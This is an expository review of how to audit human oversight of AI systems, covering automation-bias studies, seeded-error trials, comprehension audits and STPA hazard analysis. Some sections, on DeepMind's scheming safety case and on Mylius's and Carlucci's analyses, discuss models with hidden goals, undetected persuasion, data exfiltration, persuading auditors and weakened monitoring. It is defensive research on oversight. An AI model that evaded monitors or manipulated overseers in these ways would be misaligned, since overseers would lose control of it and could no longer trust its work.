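Another approach is to predict failures from the demands of each case, such as how faint a fracture is or how many steps a calculation takes. The auditor records these demands, checks which are associated with failures, and tests the resulting rule on new cases. If the rule predicts failures better than the overseers do, the auditor can use it to identify what they need to learn. The demands must be ones that affect the machine's performance, because knowing how hard problems were for people would not have helped predict ChatGPT's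 mistakes in Dreyfuss and Raux's study. Telling overseers the rule may not be enough, since many participants in that study chose badly even when the problems were sorted by colour.

None of these studies showed that a better prediction score leads to better decisions, and the most direct evidence is discouraging. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the models' wording to match the models' confidence, people judged the models' answers more accurately, but their own answers did not improve. They knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

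A radiologist who doubts a result can look at the scan again or ask a colleague, so better predictions might be more useful in a hospital. The black-box experiment also shows that people can learn to divide work better between humans and AI, although it didn't test whether higher prediction scores were the reason. An auditor should therefore treat a good prediction score as evidence about what overseers believe, and measure separately whether they act on their doubts.

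### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a different test, for companies that develop advanced AI. These companies now use AI to write most of their new code, and the staff who approve it may no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to independent auditors without help from AI.

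The auditors study the work, then call a meeting at short notice so that the staff have little time to cram. They ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what the results mean. Staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Each important aspect of the work needs at least one person who can answer questions about it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in the field often can't.

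A team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a whole department can lose its permission to release anything. The proposal forbids punishing individuals, partly because fear would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

The auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, and the auditors choose n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is:

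chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5%, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Fairly few random audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss one badly understood component.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that scrutiny is declining, based on their analysis of changes to publicly available AI software. By June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for changes with detectable AI involvement, and to 46% for changes without it. Some of the changes in the second group may have involved AI that left no trace. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, which is one reason the researchers want auditors to question people directly.

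Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real experience with them and that the grading rules need work. They designed the audits for research teams and leave extending them to other software for future research. A hospital that adapted the idea would also need to test whether people can predict the model's failures, because an engineer could explain every line of the software around a model and still not know which X-rays the model will misread.

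## Whether human reviewers catch the system's failures

A reviewer who can predict where a system fails may still approve its wrong answers, especially when other cases are waiting. A safety case that counts a human reviewer as a safeguard therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of failures that the reviewer corrects in time. Researchers have come close to measuring this rate by giving professionals wrong AI advice and recording how they respond.

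### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

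*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In this experiment, the very experienced radiologists failed to catch more than half of the wrong suggestions, and the inexperienced ones failed to catch about 80%. With a catch rate of 90%, which a safety case might assume, only one in ten would have got through.

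These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they don't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without advice. A hospital would also be unlikely to buy a system that is wrong 30% of the time. According to the review, the comparison is sound, but the percentages should not be applied directly to practice.

Experience also helped in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which the AI's errors were false alarms. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation in an artery as an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very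 experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that wrong advice doesn't affect experts, and the mammography results suggest that it does. A safety case should therefore use the catch rate of the people who will be on duty, including junior staff at night.

### Doctors who consulted a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of whether doctors with AI training would follow wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers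 inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' preferred diagnosis was also correct less often with the flawed set, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

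The effect on a doctor who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger, because only half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained an error and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all. The trial shows that the course did not prevent the harm, but it can't show whether the course reduced it, because everyone had taken it. The trial also doesn't provide a catch rate, because the scores measure the quality of a diagnosis, not how many planted errors the doctors spotted.

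A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. The light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

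Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Every doctor in the trial received flawed recommendations, so it is unclear how much of the harm from those recommendations the cues offset. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error, so if all three make the same mistake, the doctor sees a reassuring light next to a wrong answer.

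### Noticing a failure and stopping it

A reviewer who never sees an error needs different help from one who sees it too late. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and give five conditions that both depend on. A hospital could fail to meet any of them:

| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| The right information is available | The screen shows the AI's report but not the scan |
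| The overseer detects it | The reviewer overlooks one warning among dozens |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | The reviewer takes a serious error for a harmless quirk |
| The overseer is able to act | A junior doctor lacks the authority to override the result |
| An effective action is feasible | The patient has already received the drug |

The first three conditions determine how many failures the reviewer notices, and the last two how many of those the reviewer can correct:

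catch rate = share of failures noticed × share of noticed failures corrected in time

If reviewers notice 80% of failures but correct only half of those in time, they correct 40% of all failures in time. Training them to notice every failure would raise that to only 50% if they still corrected half of what they noticed in time.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Gaze measurements showed that they looked at these cases less often and for less time. A better way to override the AI would hardly have helped, because the radiologists had not noticed these cancers.

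Some reviewers reach the right judgement and then don't act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents rated breast images and separately decided on each patient's care. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed their decision about care to follow the estimate. An auditor who checked only the ratings would count these errors as caught, although the patients would have received the wrong care.

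A reviewer who is willing to act can still act too late. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. At roughly 90,000 orders a minute, even a short delay in finding the cause would have been expensive. A driver may have only seconds to intervene. An audit therefore has to record when the reviewer acts and compare that with the last moment when acting would have prevented the harm.

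Gaube and colleagues turned their conditions into a template for documenting who oversees a system and how. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests the template helps people find weaknesses in a plan, but the team did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more failures.

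### Oversight that exists only on paper

An organisation can record a human review of every decision even if the reviewers have no real chance of finding a mistake. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". The reviewer is formally part of the process but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because they have too little time, expertise, evidence or authority.

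Approval records alone rarely show whether reviewers are checking the system's outputs. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its outputs unchanged, while someone who never reads them approves 100%. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to set minimum review times, give reviewers the original evidence, and decide in advance which failures will stop the system. They also recommend monitoring how long reviews take, how often reviewers override the system, and what share of planted errors they detect. They base their argument on other research and don't estimate how common fictional oversight is.

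*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* examined DeepMind's safety case in April 2026. DeepMind argued that its usual oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, and that a model with hidden goals would therefore need the stealth of a top human to succeed. The external reviewers could not test this argument because DeepMind hadn't described who would review the model's work, who could reject it, how quickly they could intervene, or how they would shut the model down.

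They also disputed the premise that ordinary oversight of people prevents severe harm. Besides Knight Capital, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. In both cases, one change got past the ordinary controls and did enormous damage, even though nobody was trying to hide it. Because both were accidents, they don't show how well the same controls would stop deliberate sabotage.

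Another objection is that AI differs from a human workforce because many copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. The model's output may also draw on more knowledge of a narrow subject, such as computer security, than its reviewers have, and they may miss a failure because they don't understand it.

The reviewers expect oversight to weaken as trust grows and companies relax permissions to save time. If AI also helps write the software that monitors it, a fault in the AI could disable the monitoring meant to catch it.

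DeepMind's own results give some support to these doubts. In one of its tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers considered this poor evidence about a model's stealth, because the people might have been persuaded or short of time. But the reason matters less for the catch rate, because a decision that someone was too rushed to question is just as wrong.

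The reviewers argue that DeepMind's case does not justify its conclusion, but they do not claim that severe harm will follow. They acknowledge that it was unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a release or wrote it only as research.

### How to run a seeded-error trial

A seeded-error trial places known errors among a system's outputs to measure how many the reviewers catch. An auditor could run one like this:

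1. **Choose realistic errors.** Take them from the system's incident logs and technical tests, and include different kinds, such as a report on the wrong patient's scan. Ask specialists to confirm that each output is wrong and that a competent reviewer could discover this from the information provided.
2. **Hide them among ordinary outputs.** Use the same format and confident wording, and plant them about as often as the system really fails. Reviewers can know that the hospital runs such trials, but not when or in which cases.
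3. **Protect the patients.** In live work, someone else must be ready to withdraw each planted error before it affects care. Using old cases avoids this risk, but reviewers may behave differently if they know that no patient is waiting.
4. **Record both the response and its timing.** Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it before it would have caused harm. Record separately the errors that someone noticed but did not correct.
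5. **Count false alarms.** Measure how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.
6. **Compare the results with pass marks.** Set one for missed errors and one for false alarms before the trial begins. The first should be the catch rate that the safety case assumes.

The number of errors a trial needs depends on the catch rate it is meant to show. If reviewers' true catch rate is 90%, their chance of catching all of n independent errors is 0.9ⁿ. For 29 errors this is 4.7%, so a trial in which they catch all 29 supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 errors the chance is 5.2%, slightly above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

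Higher catch rates need many more errors, as does a trial that allows a miss:

| Catch rate to support | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 29-error trial is small, but a single miss means failure, so reviewers who really catch 95% of errors would pass it only 23% of the time. A hospital that fails has not yet shown that its reviewers are good enough, but it should not conclude that they are bad.

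The calculation also requires the errors to be independent. If all 29 are versions of the same mistake, a reviewer who knows about it will catch them all, and the auditor learns almost nothing about other mistakes. If the auditor spreads the 29 errors over ten reviewers, the result describes the group's average, and one reviewer who approves everything could go unnoticed.

The trial has to be large if errors appear as often as they do in real use. If the system fails in 1% of cases, reviewers have to work through 2,900 cases to encounter 29 errors. If they also wrongly reject 5% of the 2,871 correct outputs, they produce about 144 false alarms. A hospital would have to decide whether its reviewers could handle the extra work or would soon start approving doubtful cases to keep up.

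### Why people miss rare errors more often

Planting errors in a third or half of the cases, as Dratsch's and Qazi's teams did, can save auditors money, but it probably makes reviewers look better than they are. People watch less attentively when little happens, as Bainbridge described in control rooms, and even an attentive person should interpret a suspicious sign differently when errors are rare.

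Suppose an oddity is ten times as common in wrong reports as in correct ones. If 30% of all reports are wrong, a report with this oddity has about an 81% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer will probably reject it. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 9%, and the reviewer may sensibly let the report through, even though their eyesight and knowledge haven't changed.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about software that sorts mammograms by risk. A radiologist given a list with an unusually high share of cancers may unconsciously change how much evidence they need to call a case suspicious. A reviewer in a trial with many planted errors could do the same, then return to their old threshold when the trial ends.

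When errors are rare, people also have little chance to correct their trust in a system. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing difference between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. People rely on the system a little more after each uneventful day, and severe failures may be too rare to reverse this.

Neither Dratsch's experiment nor the two trials with language models varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how much the catch rate would fall in ordinary use. An auditor who can't run a full trial at the natural error frequency could get some indication from smaller trials at two different frequencies.

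### An imperfect AI as a second check

The evidence so far concerns people checking AI, but Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for using AI to check people. He was responding to the LabSafety Bench test, whose developers had concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratory use, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that people miss hazards too, especially when tired or focused on something else. An AI doesn't get tired, so it may notice what they overlook.

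In his example, a person identifies 80% of hazards and an AI identifies 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same hazard in only 6% of cases:

20% missed by the person × 30% missed by the AI = 6% missed by both

For a tired person who misses half of the hazards, the same AI would reduce the share missed to 15%. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. On this view, rejecting an AI because it misses 30% of hazards could leave people less safe.

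The 6% figure depends on the person and the AI making unrelated mistakes. If a hazard is hard to see, they may both miss it, and if the AI misses everything the person misses, the share of hazards missed stays at 20%. Radpour acknowledges this, and thinks the most dangerous situation is when people accept wrong AI output uncritically. He argues that an AI in an advisory role makes mostly different mistakes from people, but his table is calculated from that assumption and doesn't test it.

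People may also search less carefully once they have an AI to help them. The total then depends on how they respond both to its warnings and to its silence:

hazards missed = (share the AI flags × share of those flags ignored) + (share the AI misses × share of those the person also misses)

Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of hazards. They then work with an AI that flags 70% of hazards, and they ignore one in ten of its warnings. If they still miss only 20% of the hazards the AI doesn't flag, the share missed overall falls to 13% (7% from ignored warnings and 6% from hazards that neither catches). But in the gaze study, radiologists missed 61% of cancers when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. At that rate, the overall share missed would rise to about 25%, which is worse than working without the AI. The AI helps only if the person misses less than about 43% of the hazards it doesn't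 flag. Because the 61% comes from a different task, this calculation only illustrates how quickly the benefit can disappear.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. A system that is usually right could therefore help on average and still cause errors that people would not have made without it.

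A person working with a good AI doesn't automatically do as well as the better of the two would alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. That model is now old, but *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) still describes the evidence for such improvements in realistic settings as limited and mixed. Five radiology societies warn in a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

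### Measuring whether the combination is safer

Radpour wants evaluations to measure how often a person and an AI miss the same hazard and whether people act on the AI's warnings. A seeded-error trial can measure part of this, but it has to include reviewers working without AI, because a catch rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers would have made fewer mistakes by themselves.

An auditor could randomly assign comparable cases to three arrangements. In one, people work alone. In another, they see the AI's answer first and decide whether to accept it. In the third, they record their own answer before the AI checks it, which stops the AI's answer from influencing their first judgement. The auditor would also run the AI alone on every case and then compare:

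- the total share of harmful errors that remain uncorrected in each arrangement
- how often people miss an error that the AI also misses, compared with how often they miss it when working alone
- how often they act on correct warnings, and how often they wrongly change a correct answer
- the number of false alarms and the time each case takes

If people working alone miss 200 of 1,000 hazards, the AI misses 300, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 60. Radpour's multiplication therefore predicts that the AI can catch about 140 of the 200 hazards that people miss. If the trial finds that both miss 140, the AI can catch at most 60. This comparison assumes that people search as carefully with the AI as without it, so the auditor also has to observe them working together.

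If fewer harmful errors remain when people use the AI, at a realistic failure rate and with tolerable false alarms, Radpour is right about that task and the hospital has a good reason to use an imperfect system. If more remain, the human reviewer does not make up for the AI's mistakes. The result could differ between a quiet morning and a night shift, because tired people benefit most in Radpour's figures but may also be the most willing to stop looking when the AI flags nothing.

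## Hazard analysis that treats a mistaken belief as a cause

A seeded-error trial can show whether reviewers catch the errors an auditor plants, but the auditor first has to work out which beliefs the system's safety depends on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding those beliefs. It treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen even if every part works as designed, because the person or machine in control may be acting on an incorrect model of the situation.

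The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX depended on a belief about pilots that two crashes called into question. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation, not AI. Its engineers knew the rules it followed, unlike those of a neural network, but the assessment still went wrong.

### What MCAS did

Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. The software countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked.

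MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. Its main input was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured this angle, and a high reading from either could activate MCAS. The threshold depended on the aircraft's speed. When MCAS pushed the nose down, pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

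In October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS responded to the false reading, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight falsely read about 59 degrees higher than the right one, and that aircraft also crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

### The four steps

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the handbook's method. The steps are easy to fill in for the 737 MAX with hindsight.

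Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the aircraft pushes its nose down when it shouldn't. Analysts reverse this hazard to get a safety constraint that the aircraft must not do this. A second constraint is that if it does, the pilots must be able to notice and recover in time.

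The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends commands, known as control actions, and receives feedback. MCAS and the pilots both control the stabiliser. MCAS gets its feedback from a sensor, and the pilots get theirs from instruments, alerts and the feel of the controls. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are also controllers, because Boeing designs the aircraft and the FAA approves the design.

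Every controller acts on a process model, which is its belief about the state and behaviour of what it controls. For a machine, this "belief" is just the data and assumptions in its software. An overseer's idea of what an AI system can do is part of the overseer's process model, so a mismatch between the system's capabilities and the overseer's expectations is an error in that model.

In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could become unsafe. A command that is right in one situation can be dangerous in another, so they consider four possibilities for every command. The table applies them to MCAS and to the cut-out switches, which pilots use to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser.

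| Possibility | MCAS pushes the nose down | Pilots use the cut-out switches |
|---|---|---|
| Not done when needed | The nose is dangerously high and MCAS does nothing | MCAS keeps pushing the nose down and the pilots leave the motor on |
| Done when harmful | The nose is not too high | The motor is working properly and the pilots need it |
| Wrong time or order | MCAS acts again just after the pilots have corrected it | The pilots disconnect the motor before they have raised the nose enough |
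| Wrong duration | MCAS continues after the nose has come down far enough | The pilots reconnect the motor while the sensor is still wrong |

Finally, analysts write loss scenarios that explain why each unsafe action might occur. The controller may have correct feedback and still choose badly, or its feedback may be wrong or late. The right command may also never reach the machinery, or may reach it without having the expected effect.

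Three such scenarios show how wrong beliefs can combine:

| Controller | Wrong belief | Why it seems reasonable | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The nose is too high | A sensor shows a high angle | Pushes the nose down |
| Pilots | The main problem is the airspeed and altitude readings | Several alerts concern those readings | Disconnect the motor too late |
| Boeing and the FAA | Pilots will recognise the fault immediately | FAA guidance allows this assumption | Approve a design that depends on a quick response |

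The pilots' scenario is a possibility for analysts to investigate, as the NTSB did not establish what the crews believed. It is the easiest of the three to overlook because the pilots' mistake would depend on alerts unrelated to MCAS's own commands.

### What the assessment assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't. It told the NTSB that its assessment made four assumptions about this:

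- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. On this basis it rated the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four categories. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training, so a mistaken belief about people can lead to weaker requirements for equipment.

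Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a flight simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser directly, as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the pilots' response to the movement, regardless of the cause.

On the accident flights, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. It also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing's tests did not simulate these other effects along with the stabiliser movement. A test modelled on a seeded-error trial would have introduced the false sensor reading itself and let all its consequences appear together.

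Pilots had also received little help in recognising the fault. According to a summary in the magazine Flying, Boeing left out specific MCAS training because it assumed that pilots would see a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar problem. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual be changed to include the effects of a false reading and an instruction to keep the stabiliser motor disconnected for the rest of the flight.

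### How three crews responded

The crew of the aircraft's previous Lion Air flight had faced the same fault. After the stabiliser moved automatically several times, the captain disconnected its motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

On the next flight, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the motor was reconnected shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

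These accounts come from preliminary investigations, and three flights are too few to calculate a catch rate. But they show why an assessment has to cover more than recognition, since the Ethiopian crew apparently found the right switches and still could not recover.

### What investigators recommended and what has changed

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that investigators had found a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what its crews experienced. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which fall into four groups:

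- **Reassess existing aircraft.** Boeing should redo the 737 MAX assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of every alert that could accompany the fault. Other manufacturers should do the same for their airliners, and both should change designs, procedures or training where necessary.
- **Inform other regulators.** The FAA should encourage them to check whether aircraft they certify have the same weakness.
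- **Test assumptions about pilots.** The FAA should develop methods for this and then make them part of certification.
- **Help pilots set priorities.** The FAA should set standards for tools that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear, and then require such tools.

The problem was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

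STPA now has a more formal place in aviation. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, included it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024). *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents AIR6913, a document on using STPA to supplement the usual safety assessment for civil aircraft.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the views of experts from the FAA, ICAO, NASA and the European and Brazilian aviation regulators. The experts considered the weak treatment of human behaviour in safety assessments a known gap for which regulators still had no clear solution or effective guidance.

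### Wrong beliefs about AI systems

In a control structure, an AI system can be a controller that acts on its own process model, like MCAS, or the thing that a person controls, like the stabiliser. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), the AI is part of what a human controls, and the human's process model can be wrong in both directions. An overseer who underestimates the AI may rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system, while one who overestimates it may give it a task it can't do and depend on the result.

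A hospital could use the same reasoning on a program that reads X-rays. Suppose the unsafe action is a radiologist accepting a wrong "normal" result. In one scenario, the radiologist believes the program received the scan when it didn't, which the auditor can investigate with an input ablation. In another, the radiologist knows about the program's weakness but sees the warning too late, so better training would not help.

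Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied all four steps to a hypothetical AI company that uses a model of unknown trustworthiness for research. The model can work with the company's confidential code, and the loss to prevent is that this code leaves the company. Several of his loss scenarios involve a wrong process model:

- Staff detect an attempt to send out data but believe that closer monitoring makes it safe to let the model finish its work.
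- Software that clears the model's memory between tasks treats the reset as complete, although nothing checks this.
- The designers assume that the model cannot persuade a human auditor to approve suspicious work.

In the first scenario, the detection system works. The staff's belief about the remaining danger causes the delay, along with commercial pressure and security staff's lack of authority to insist on a shutdown. An assessor who tested only whether the monitor raises an alarm would record a success.

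Mylius compared his results with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same situation and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. The sketch was never meant to be complete, so the comparison shows that STPA can add to a preliminary argument, but not that it would improve on a thorough safety case. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

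### Following one hazard to a late shutdown

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which an AI agent writes code inside the company that developed it. They used public documents to describe a generic company. Of their eight hazards, H-4 describes the gap most directly. In H-4, the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the deployed model.

They derived three constraints from it:

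1. Safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the model can actually do and how independently it works.
2. If they fall short, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
3. If the mismatch has already caused harm, the company must stop the model, examine everything it did during that period and repair the damage. It may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the capabilities the model has shown.

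Tests give only a lower limit on a model's ability, so a company can wrongly believe it meets the first constraint. This makes the second constraint important, because it requires the company to keep looking for a mismatch after deployment.

One unsafe control action linked to H-4 is that the safety team shuts down a copy of the model too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team has the authority and the technical means to stop it. In one loss scenario that could explain the delay, a warning signal sits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches the team. Until it arrives, the team's process model is wrong because they believe the agent is working normally.

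The public documents behind the study suggest that human review happens around 30 minutes after an agent's session ends. That delay might be acceptable if the agent only drafts code for a person to run later, but it could be far too long for a more autonomous agent that can run the code itself.

An auditor could test this scenario by triggering a harmless warning and checking whether the team stops the agent before it could have done damage. A faster warning would not help in another of the study's scenarios, where the team receives accurate information but doesn't recognise the danger because its idea of a threat doesn't include that kind of harm.

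Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how ordinary changes can weaken a system. They point out that a model upgrade can suddenly create a mismatch if the monitoring is still set up for the previous model. If the safety case named the model version, the auditor would at least know when to repeat the analysis.

### Whether STPA finds more than failure mode and effects analysis

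In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part could fail and trace the consequences up to the whole system. This suits a sensor or a valve, and a careful FMEA of the angle-of-attack sensor could well have revealed both the MCAS movement and the accompanying alerts. FMEA is less suited to finding accidents in which nothing breaks, or to explaining why a pilot might misread a set of correct alerts. In STPA, analysts start with the losses and work out what each controller would have to believe for a harmful action to seem right. Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA because they were mainly looking for risks that arise from interactions between people, software and company rules.

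The best evidence that STPA finds additional hazards comes from the evaluation by aviation regulators. Experts learned the method and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard assessments. The slides *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describe one of these systems, software that can shut down an engine stuck at high thrust. If the software wrongly registers that the aircraft is on the ground, it may shut down an engine in flight.

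The analysis found three design flaws that could shut down both engines. One could do so without any component failing, if the pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Another team then collected records of actual events, which the analysts had not seen. In 2016 and 2018, the software had caused both engines to stop on aircraft in service, and the flaws behind these events matched those the analysts had found. Neither event led to an accident. After the 2018 event, maintenance staff couldn't find the cause because no component had failed.

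This is stronger evidence than a list of theoretical hazards, but it isn't a controlled comparison. A second team might have found some of the same flaws with FMEA by taking a fresh look. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same system, information and time, and count the real hazards each team missed as well as those it found. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he has an interest in the method's success.

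The same project asked the experts whether STPA would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, and 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% gave no answer. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 16 people, and the experts already knew what had gone wrong. Their answers are informed opinions and don't establish that Boeing would have found the problem in time by using STPA.

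Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, which Thomas also co-wrote. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They concluded that if they had done the analysis earlier, the defects they found would probably have led to changes that prevented at least four major incidents. The study suggests that STPA can be done with a modest amount of staff time, but it relies on a judgement made after the incidents had happened.

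### What the analysts can miss

STPA gives analysts questions to ask, but they still have to work out which beliefs to question. A team that shared Boeing's confidence in pilots could have drawn a control structure in which the crew sees the trim wheel move and disconnects the motor, and the diagram would have looked complete. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard.

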